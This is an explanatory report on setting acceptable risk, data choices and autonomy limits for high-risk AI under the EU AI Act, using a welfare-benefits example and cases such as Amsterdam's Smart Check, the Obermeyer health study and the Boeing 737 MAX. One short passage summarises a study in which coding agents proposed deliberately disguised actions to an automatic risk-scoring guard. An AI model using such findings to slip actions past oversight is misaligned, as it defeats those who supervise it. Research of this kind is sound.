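Under the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle, an organisation has to keep reducing a risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain that it can generally leave out a measure only if the burden would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. In some versions, the greater the risk, the larger the disproportion has to be.

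Suppose the agency uses setting B and could telephone every flagged claimant before deciding, at €20 a call or €69,000 a year. If the calls prevented 250 wrongful stoppages a year, they would cost €276 for each one, and the agency would struggle to call that grossly disproportionate to the loss of someone's income. ALARP would require the calls even if the agency were already below 500.

The main advantage of the method is that an organisation cannot stop improving once it has reached a target. Its weakness is that it sets no upper limit on risk, so a large risk can still count as being as low as reasonably practicable if every further measure is too expensive.

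European regulators have been wary of letting manufacturers consider costs when deciding how far to reduce risk. The 2009 version of ISO 14971 treated the European duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP. The European Commission objected in 2010, and a later version excluded economic considerations for the European market. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the industry group for bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document, so the strict rule gave companies a reason to hide costs that they still considered.

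The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used "as far as possible", but the final text uses the European Parliament's wording, "as far as technically feasible". Parliament also wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and measures to be weighed against the system's potential benefits, but neither phrase is in the final Article 9. However, the article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and the measures must be "appropriate and targeted". *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects acceptable residual risk with proportionality and with the principle of keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). That reading is plausible, but the text of the Act does not settle it.

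#### Benefit against risk

EU law on medical devices requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. ISO's guidance gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. Lowering its power would make it safer, but below a certain level the unit would no longer work, so the manufacturer does not have to lower the power that far.

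The same test can also rule out a system whose risks remain too high for the good it does, however hard the provider has worked to reduce them. In the benefits example, setting A can prevent at most 4,000 wrong payments, which at a ratio of nine to one outweighs only 444 wrongful stoppages. In setting B, 2,500 prevented payments outweigh only 277. Either setting could therefore stay within the limit of 500 and still do more harm than paying every claim. To do more good than harm, reviewers would have to catch over 95% of wrong flags in setting A and about 71% in setting B. An agency that accepts the nine-to-one ratio should choose a limit below 500.

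The method suits medicine because the same patient often bears the risk and receives the benefit. In the welfare benefits example, claimants risk losing their income while the agency saves money. Whether Article 9 allows benefits to be weighed against risks is also disputed. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the AI Act does not weigh a system's benefits against its risks. Others argue that the word "acceptable" is broad enough to allow benefits to be considered, and that the Act's stated aim of supporting innovation favours doing so.

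#### No worse than current practice

The agency could also compare the system with what its staff do now. If caseworkers without the model wrongly stopped 700 valid payments a year, the limit would be 700, and reviewers would need to catch 92.6% of wrong flags in setting A or 26.3% in setting B. Under a related principle in European railway safety law, companies maintain the existing level of safety and improve it where reasonably practicable.

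Comparing a system's error rate with that of current practice means nobody has to put a price on a lost payment, and it prevents an agency from rejecting a system that would make fewer mistakes than its staff. But many organisations do not know their current error rate because they have never re-examined a random sample of old decisions. The comparison also has to include both false positives and false negatives, and the groups they affect, since 700 mistakes spread across all claimants are different from 700 concentrated on people with irregular incomes. If current practice is bad, this method also sets a low standard for the new system.

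The methods work best together. Current practice can set the maximum acceptable risk, the benefit–risk test can show whether the system is worth having, and ALARP can reduce the risk below what either would allow. Someone still has to judge how bad a wrongful stoppage is.

### Who should decide

Article 9 and the draft standard leave the provider to judge how much risk is acceptable. One practical argument for this is that the provider knows the system and what it was built for. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act's criteria are often abstract, so providers and deployers must do part of the concrete assessment themselves.

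The obvious objection to letting providers decide how much risk is acceptable is self-interest. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that commercial providers gain by resolving uncertainties in favour of lower costs. They cite Google's announcement in January 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, which they attribute to competition with OpenAI. A public agency does not make profits, but a limited budget can also give it a reason to favour lower costs. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter by Smuha and Yeung, makes the broader criticism that many of the Act's key provisions delegate regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or effective redress.

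Standards bodies are an unlikely alternative. Industry specialists usually dominate them, and consumer groups find it hard to be heard. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC, calls this particularly problematic where standards support laws on fundamental rights. The European Trade Union Confederation did contribute to the draft standard prEN 18228, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. But the draft names no acceptable level of risk, so even full participation in writing it would not have settled how many wrongful stoppages an agency may cause.

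Fraser and Bello y Villarino want politically legitimate regulators and the people affected to guide these judgements. They quote the European Commission's statement from 2000 that judging acceptable risk is "an eminently political responsibility". A regulator is less exposed to commercial pressure than a provider and can treat similar systems alike. It could set a limit for a single use, such as the share of valid claimants who may lose a benefit payment, but it would struggle to set one figure for every use.

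Affected people know things about how severe a harm is that neither providers nor regulators can easily find out. A claimant can explain how losing a payment affects their ability to pay rent. But taking part in standard-setting requires money, time and technical knowledge, and many groups do not meet the eligibility rules. Even reading the draft can be expensive. The German-English edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), costs at least €173.40. Parliament's version of Article 9 would have involved experts and external stakeholders "when relevant", but the final version leaves this out. Participants may also disagree, because claimants and taxpayers may want different limits.

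The threshold formula suggests a way to divide the work. The provider is best placed to measure the number of wrong flags, as long as someone independent can check the result. Setting the ratio between the two harms is a value judgement, and technical expertise gives the provider no special authority over it. The agency could ask claimants about the harm of a stopped payment, have the minister or the legislature approve the limit, and leave the testing to its engineers. Article 9 neither prevents nor requires this.

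### Whether rights can be traded like costs

Some critics would reject the calculation itself. A person who meets the conditions for a benefit has a right to it, and on this view the state cannot justify taking away one person's income by pointing to money it saved on nine others. Anyone who puts a number on the harm accepts that enough savings could outweigh it.

The law balances rights all the time, which answers the claim that they can never be balanced. The AI Act, for example, prohibits certain uses of AI but makes exceptions, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* explains that these rest on weighing the harm to fundamental rights against important public interests or other rights. The Act's example gives less support to a provider that sets its own error limit, because an elected legislature struck the Act's balance in public, and a provider has no such mandate.

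A stronger reply is that every threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody has stated it. An agency that stops payments when the probability that they are wrong reaches 0.5 treats a wrongful stoppage as being as bad as a wrong payment, and one that waits until 0.8 treats it as four times as bad. Refusing to state the ratio doesn't protect claimants, because it leaves them no figure to challenge. This is a good argument for publishing the ratio, but it can't show that any particular ratio is right.

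An agency can also accept part of the objection. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes assessing harm to rights through the risk that a system leads to breaches of legal obligations, and argues that a suitable account of legal risk also makes it possible to assess the effect on rights directly. An agency following this approach would first ask which legal duties a stoppage could breach, such as a duty not to discriminate or to hear the claimant first. No financial saving would excuse such a breach. The limit of 500 would apply only to mistakes that remain after a lawful procedure, and the people affected would still need a quick way to get their money back.

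## Choosing the data and what the system predicts

A limit of 500 wrongful stoppages a year is useful only if the agency can tell which claims are invalid. Both the agency and the model rely on the agency's records for this. The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is called its label. Developers usually test the model against the same label, so a fault in the label distorts both the predictions and the count of errors.

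### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the AI Act covers three sets of data. The provider uses training data to build the model and validation data to tune it, and keeps testing data aside for a final check. Schnitzer and colleagues quote the article as requiring all three to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements depend on the system's intended purpose, so an error-free archive of pension claims could still be the wrong data for a model that scores housing benefit claims.

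The provider must also look for, prevent and correct biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. If a system does not learn from data, for instance because experts wrote its rules by hand, these duties cover only the testing data.

The article doesn't say how representative the data must be or how to measure fairness. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise this ambiguity and argue that it creates a liability risk that deters investment. But measures of fairness conflict with one another, and writing one into the Act would have imposed it on every use.

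A provider makes five choices about data, and each limits something that it or the deployer will need later.

| Choice | In the benefits example | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to predict | Fraud, or any incorrect claim | What a score means, and so what an explanation can tell a caseworker |
| Records that stand in for it | Past decisions to stop a payment | Which errors a test can detect |
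| People missing from the records | Claimants nobody investigated | Whether the tested error rates hold for everyone |
| Variables admitted | Income, address, nationality | Whether the grounds for a flag are lawful and fair |
| Data available at the moment of decision | Payroll records that arrive late | Whether the system works in use as it did in tests |

### The quantity to predict

The agency wants to find invalid claims, but it has to decide whether "invalid" means fraud, honest mistakes or any overpayment above a certain sum. A model that predicts any mistake will flag many people who misread a form, and no explanation of the score can distinguish them from people who lied.

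The city of Amsterdam built a model that predicted whether a welfare application was "investigation-worthy". According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, as expected for cases drawn from past investigations, while a council representing benefit recipients put fraud at around 3% of applications. A caseworker who took the flag as a sign of probable fraud would have misunderstood it.

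### Records that stand in for the quantity

Organisations often have no record of what they want to predict, so they use something they did record, called a proxy label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a proxy label in US health care. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial model to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assessed about 200 million people a year. The model predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It did not use race as an input.

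The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital with their later costs and health. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, so the model was well calibrated for cost, but the Black patients were sicker. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients received less care than White patients with the same number of conditions, so their costs were $1,801 a year lower. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the gap in health closed, the Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

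Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models in the same way on different labels. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. But the model trained on conditions was worse at identifying high-cost patients, and its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. The number of conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients are also less likely to get a diagnosis, the true gap is larger than the study found. Blood pressure and laboratory results showed a gap in the same direction as the diagnoses.

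Human review corrected little of this. Doctors saw the scores and information from the records of patients above the 55th percentile, and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Selecting the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

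The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the bias by 84% on the study's measure, with the same kinds of input and the same training process. The fault was therefore in the label, and it went unnoticed because the usual test compared predicted costs with actual costs.

### Claims that nobody checked

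Even a good label is useless for cases where nobody recorded it. An agency learns whether a claim is invalid only if someone investigates, and a court learns whether a defendant would miss trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call labels that depend on such decisions selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, child welfare, lending and financial auditing.

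Developers sometimes label cases as negative when no one has checked them. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) notes that many models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, count untested patients as not having it. If doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, the model can learn that the less-tested group is healthier.

The benefits example shows the size of the error. Suppose half of the 100,000 claims come from tenants and half from homeowners, and 5% of each group's claims are invalid. Past inspectors checked a random 20% of tenants' claims and a random 10% of homeowners' claims, and recognised every invalid claim they checked.

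| | Tenants | Homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Invalid claims | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Claims checked | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Invalid claims found | 500 | 250 |
| Recorded rate of invalid claims | 1% | 0.5% |

A model trained on these records would treat tenants as twice as risky as homeowners, although the two groups are equally likely to make invalid claims. A caseworker could not detect this error from a claimant's file, because the file doesn't show how many homeowners the inspectors did not check. An explanation that named "tenant" as a reason for the score would accurately describe the model without revealing the error. Testing the model on other claims from the same records would also confirm the pattern. If the agency then used the scores to choose whom to check next, it would find even more invalid claims among tenants.

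The developer could instead train the model only on checked claims. That works in this example because inspectors found 5% of the checked claims invalid in both groups. But inspectors rarely choose at random. If they had checked the 5,000 homeowners' claims that looked most suspicious and found 500 invalid, the rate would be 10%, and the model would treat homeowners as twice as risky as the other group. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the general problem. A model trained this way estimates how likely an outcome is among cases that a person already suspected, which may differ from how likely it is among all cases.

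More advanced statistics can help only if the developer makes assumptions about the unchecked claims. The records in the table are compatible with any rate of invalid claims from 1% to 81% among tenants and from 0.5% to 90.5% among homeowners, depending on how many of the unchecked claims are invalid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) narrows such ranges to a single estimate by assuming that the recorded variables account for who was checked, and that every kind of case had some chance of being checked. The first assumption fails if an inspector decides whether to check a claim based on the claimant's manner in an interview and nobody records it. The 2018 paper proposes using the experts' judgement as the label wherever they consistently agree. This fills gaps in the records, but if all inspectors overlook the same kind of invalid claim,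 the model will learn to overlook it too.

The most dependable remedy is to check some claims at random, whatever their score. Checking 1,000 random claims in each group would let the agency estimate that group's rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, which is enough to show that the recorded 1% and 0.5% are far too low. About 1,900 of the 2,000 people checked would have valid claims, so the agency should keep paying everyone it checks until their check is finished.

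### The variables admitted

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how an unjustified variable can contribute to harm. The tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to build risk profiles of applicants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned in January 2021.

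The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used applicants' second nationality to assess applications, fight organised fraud and classify risk automatically. None of these uses was necessary, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines. The tax authority should have deleted the data in January 2014 but still held records of 1.4 million people with dual nationality in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The regulator called the processing discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. Its findings concern the use of nationality data, so they don't show how many of the false accusations began with the algorithm.

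A caseworker who noticed that nationality had raised a parent's score could have disregarded it, but by then the authority had singled the parent out for scrutiny because of their nationality.

The same tax authority received a separate fine for its blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, says that many entries were wrong and that the authority had registered people as possible fraudsters by mistake. A developer who used such a list as an input or a label would pass these errors on to the system's scores.

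### Data available at the moment of decision

A database of closed cases usually contains information that nobody had when the claims arrived. Suppose the agency's records include the number of letters sent to each claimant. Investigations produce letters, so this number would predict invalid claims very well in a test. But it is zero for everyone on the day a new claim comes in, so the model would lose one of its best variables, and reviewers would face many more errors than expected from the test.

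To avoid this, the developer has to rebuild each past case as it stood on the day of the decision, which is possible only if the records show when each entry was made. The cost model in the health care study used one year's insurance claims to predict the next year's costs, so its inputs came before the outcome.

Some useful data arrive too late for the model to use. If payroll records take two months to arrive, the agency can delay payments until it has them or score claims without them. If it scores claims without them, caseworkers should receive the records before they decide whether to stop a payment.

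### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these problems when it began designing its welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find more incorrect applications and avoid bias. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose scores are easy to trace to their inputs. The 15 variables included assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid variables that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

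It then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
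| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants because this spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

The measures are linked, so improving one can worsen another. The share of flags that are wrong equals the share of applicants wrongly flagged divided by the share flagged. If the city had cut the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged from 17.7% to 13.7% while still flagging 53.0% of them, 25.8% of their flags would have been wrong, against 39.6% for Dutch applicants, and the gap on that measure would have more than doubled.

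To reduce the bias, the city changed the weight of each training case. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The difference in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared but, as expected from the arithmetic, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The model also became less fair to parents, a group the city had not examined.

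According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry also described how one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the application. Staff would be trained against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. These measures could correct individual flags but not change whom the model selected.

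The city tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved to be investigated.

The threshold was probably too low for ordinary applications, because more than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. The new applications may have differed from the old ones, and with so few cases, chance could account for some of the difference.

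The project manager told reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. Some of the team wanted another year of testing, but the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the project was a fundamentally bad idea because past behaviour is no basis for judging what citizens will do. A data scientist who had worked on it said that stopping meant going back to caseworkers, who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. The pilot supports the decision to drop this model, which increased investigations but was no better at finding errors. It does not show that every such model must fail, and it did not correct the caseworkers' bias.

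### Removing sensitive variables

Leaving nationality out of a model prevents the direct use that the Dutch regulator condemned and spares the organisation from holding data it may not need. It doesn't make the model fair, because other variables carry some of the same information, as they did in the health care model without race and the Amsterdam model without nationality. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of parole decisions, where the number of previous offences can reflect biased policing. Developers who want to remove all bias by leaving out variables may have to remove nearly all the data.

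Removing data such as disability status can even create errors. Suppose disabled claimants often receive irregular payments that reimburse them for care. A model without this information may treat the payments as hidden income and flag more valid claims from disabled people.

The most serious problem arises when an organisation deletes the sensitive data, because it can then no longer compare error rates between groups. It is often better to keep the data for testing but leave it out of the model. Data protection law makes this difficult for "special categories" such as ethnic origin, health and religion. Nationality, age and gender are not special categories, although they are still personal data.

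Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI, without obliging them to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems can already use the permission to prepare for their own duty to look for bias.

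The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies asked in January for the permission to use sensitive data to correct bias to remain limited to what is strictly necessary. The final text includes that limit. An organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict access, keep them from other parties and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

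The deletion rule is based on the assumption that a bias stays corrected. In Amsterdam, the bias seemed to be corrected before the pilot but then reappeared in another form. A provider that had deleted its data on ethnic origin after the first correction would have to collect the data again, and justify doing so, before it could detect the new form of bias.

### Documentation that lets others check

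A datasheet is a document that accompanies a dataset and describes why someone collected the data, whom the data cover and leave out, how people labelled them, how the developers cleaned them and which uses they are unsuitable for. A provenance record shows where each field came from, when its value was entered and which version of the data went into which model. Annex IV of the AI Act requires the technical documentation to include this kind of information where relevant, including the origin of the data and the labelling procedure. Small and medium-sized companies may provide it in a simplified form.

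The most useful datasheet entry for the benefits agency would be the share of claims that inspectors checked in each group and how they chose those claims. With the figures of 20% and 10%, an inspector could see within minutes that the difference between tenants and homeowners was false. A datasheet with only the number of claims and the recorded rates would hide this.

Amsterdam documented its work unusually well and released its code and several versions of the model. But when the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not split the data into the same training and test sets as before. Its results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report, although the overall findings were the same. Teodorescu and colleagues propose that providers keep a time-stamped, encrypted copy of the data for auditors, which would prevent this problem.

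Data protection law stopped the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists wrote the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and returned only totals. Article 4a's ban on access by other parties may lead outside auditors of high-risk systems to use the same arrangement. This arrangement protects the people in the data, but the auditor has to trust the organisation under examination to run the tests and report the results honestly.

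## Deciding what the system may do without a person

Once an organisation knows roughly how often its model is wrong, it has to decide which outputs may take effect before anyone reviews them. The limit it sets is the system's autonomy bound. In the benefits example, the bound depends on the action. The agency pays unflagged claims automatically, but only a caseworker may stop a payment.

### Levels of automation

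Research on this question began with machines that people steered from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators and computers could share control of underwater vehicles, and proposed a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the operator. Most systems that influence high-stakes decisions fall somewhere between:

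- At level 4, the computer suggests one action.
- At level 5, it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves.
- At level 6, it carries out the suggestion unless the operator vetoes it within a set time.
- At level 7, it acts first and then informs the operator.

Levels 5 and 6 look almost the same, but when the operator is away from the desk, the computer does nothing at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

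A single number for a system's level of automation doesn't show that the system may automate one part of a task fully and another part not at all. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided a task into four functions, each of which can have its own level. The benefits agency automates these functions differently for the two groups of claims.

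| Function | Unflagged claims | Flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | System | System, then caseworker |
| Analysing it | System | System, then caseworker |
| Choosing an action | System | Caseworker |
| Carrying it out | System | Caseworker |

The same division helps check a claim that people make the final decision. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a hiring process they studied with a bank. Software extracts information from CVs, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist, and recruiters decide whom to hire. The recruiters make the final decision about applicants on the shortlist, but the software has in effect rejected everyone below the cut-off, unless a recruiter looks beyond the list.

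How far to automate each function depends partly on what happens when the automation fails. In an experiment with thirty people, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several levels of automation in a simulated control task. In normal operation, automating the execution of actions helped most. But when the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Results were also worse when people and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. The experiment was small, but it suggests that combining human and machine work is not always a safe compromise.

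Recent scales for AI agents start from the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, one for each role the user can take. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over at any time. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver has to agree only to certain risky steps, and an observer can only watch. Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a simple program that does sums in the background run for weeks unsupervised.

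Under the scheme in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent may have permission to take part in a payment but still need a person's approval before the payment goes out.

### What an autonomy bound has to settle

A level such as "approver" is too general for an engineer to build or an inspector to test. Setting a usable limit on the system requires at least six decisions, shown here with rules the benefits agency might adopt.

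| Decision | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Which cases | Automatic payment covers only unflagged claims of types included in testing |
| Which actions | The system may pay a claim or refer it, but never stop or reduce a payment |
| How large an effect | A person approves any single payment above €2,000 |
| How fast | Payments leave in daily batches, so staff can halt a faulty batch |
| Whether it can be undone | A person approves any step that the agency cannot reverse |
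| What happens if nobody responds | Payment goes ahead ten days after a flag that no one has reviewed |

The rules have to work together because a limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. In setting B, the agency could pay all 2,500 unflagged invalid claims without exceeding €2,000 on any of them. It is also hard to judge whether a decision can be reversed. The agency can repay a claimant whose benefit it wrongly stopped, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. It can ask for a wrong payment back, but the recipient may have already spent it on food.

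Organisations are most likely to forget the last rule. Suppose the agency uses setting A but has staff to review only 4,000 of the 13,500 flags, chosen at random. If the system holds the other 9,500 payments until someone responds, about 6,700 people with valid claims go without their money, although no person decided that they should. If it pays after ten days, about 2,800 invalid claims get through. The model, the threshold and the number of caseworkers are the same in both cases. The hold would also arguably be a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though the agency's procedures promise a human review.

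### Deferring uncertain cases

The usual way to decide which cases the system may settle is deferral, which means passing a case to a person. In the simplest version, the system settles a case if its confidence is above a threshold set by the developer, and defers it otherwise. Raising the threshold normally lowers the error rate among the settled cases, but it also sends more cases to people.

The benefits agency's system can settle a claim without a person only by paying it, so it should do this only when the model assigns a high probability that the claim is valid.

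| Policy | Claims paid automatically | Invalid claims among them |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 86,500 | 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Setting B | 96,550 | 2,500 (2.6%) |
| Pay everyone | 100,000 | 5,000 (5%) |

The 2.6% error rate is an average over many easy claims. Among the claims that only setting B pays automatically, the error rate is the 15% calculated earlier, and an agency choosing between the two settings should use that figure.

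Sometimes no risk threshold works well. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) tested an automatic guard on 125 actions proposed by coding agents, most of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. The guard gave each action a risk score and let the low-scoring ones proceed. To let no dangerous action through, it had to refer almost all the safe ones to a person too. With a stronger model scoring the actions, the guard could safely let only a very small share of them proceed.

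#### Learning when to defer

A confidence threshold does not reflect whether a reviewer would do better than the model. Suppose the model gets 10% of claims from self-employed people wrong, and caseworkers get 15% wrong. On claims from recently separated couples, the model gets 8% wrong and caseworkers get 2% wrong. There are 1,000 claims of each kind, and caseworkers have time to review only 1,000 in total.

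Without deferral, the model makes 180 mistakes. A confidence threshold would send the self-employed claims to reviewers, because the model's confidence in them is lower, and the total would rise to 230. Deferring the separated couples' claims instead would reduce it to 120. Learned deferral methods are meant to find this second rule by training on the model's and the reviewers' errors together.

These methods require records of what reviewers decided on similar cases, along with the correct answers, which many organisations lack. The rule also goes out of date when staff change or get tired. Turan notes that most of these methods assume a reviewer's ability stays constant. One recent exception models fatigue, and another limits how many cases each reviewer receives.

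#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a hand-picked threshold with one that carries a statistical guarantee. The basic version works as follows:

1. The developer sets aside n cases with known outcomes that the model has not trained on.
2. For each one, the developer calculates a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome.
3. The developer chooses a tolerated error rate, α, and sorts the misfit scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
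4. For a new case, the system lists every outcome whose misfit score would be no higher than the cut-off.

With 999 cases and a tolerated error rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 950th smallest score. The system can settle a new claim if the list for that claim contains only "valid", and it defers if the list contains both outcomes or neither.

The list is guaranteed to contain the true outcome with a probability of at least 1 − α, however poor the model is, although a poor model produces more lists with both outcomes and so more deferrals. If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 others, its misfit score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the first 950. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. This condition holds for random draws from one unchanging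 population, but it fails when the benefit rules change between the old claims and the new ones, or when inspectors picked the old claims because they looked suspicious.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee may not limit the errors that matter. Since 95% of the agency's claims are valid, a system that listed only "valid" for every claim would meet a 5% error tolerance while paying every invalid claim.

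A better design calibrates on invalid claims alone. The random check of 2,000 claims described earlier would find about a hundred of them. Suppose it finds 99, and the agency automatically pays only new claims that score below the 20th lowest of these. By the same ranking argument as before, a new invalid claim then has at most a 20% chance of being paid without review, which is the rate in setting A. That limit applies to the average over all the samples the agency might have drawn. With a sample this small, the true rate for the agency's actual cut-off could easily be anywhere between 13% and 28%.

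#### Confident errors

Deferral sends a person the cases that the model scores as difficult, but it does not catch errors that the model scores the same as thousands of easy cases.

Suppose that, of the 1,000 invalid claims setting A misses, 500 rest on forged payslips that match every other record. The model gives these claims and 49,500 valid ones the same 1% chance of being invalid. The scores are perfectly calibrated, since exactly 1% of the 50,000 claims are invalid. But caseworkers would have to review all 50,000 to find the 500, and with only the same records to check, they would probably approve the claims with forged payslips too.

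The gaps in data described in the previous section also cause confident errors, since the model may score a type of claim as safe when nobody has checked claims of that type. An organisation therefore needs some safeguards that do not depend on the model's confidence, such as a random sample for review, a maximum payment, or a rule that sends every new type of claim to a person.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

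The best-documented case of a badly set limit on a system's autonomy is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX, which was conventional flight-control software that followed fixed rules and used no AI. After MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, official investigations reconstructed how Boeing had designed it.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down when the nose pointed too steeply into the oncoming air. The 2020 final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes how its authority grew. The original version worked only at high speed, needed signals of both a steep angle and a high load on the aircraft, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the load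 condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it, so repeated activations could move the stabiliser by more than 2.5 degrees in total.

The aircraft had two sensors for measuring the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single faulty reading was now enough to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing assumed that pilots faced with such a failure would recognise the stabiliser's movement and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, according to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the sensor fault behind it, so the test pilots did not face the airspeed and altitude warnings or the shaking control column that the fault would also set off. The House committee found that one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to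 respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. US guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

Airline pilots did not know they had this role. In 2016 Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that it had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS.

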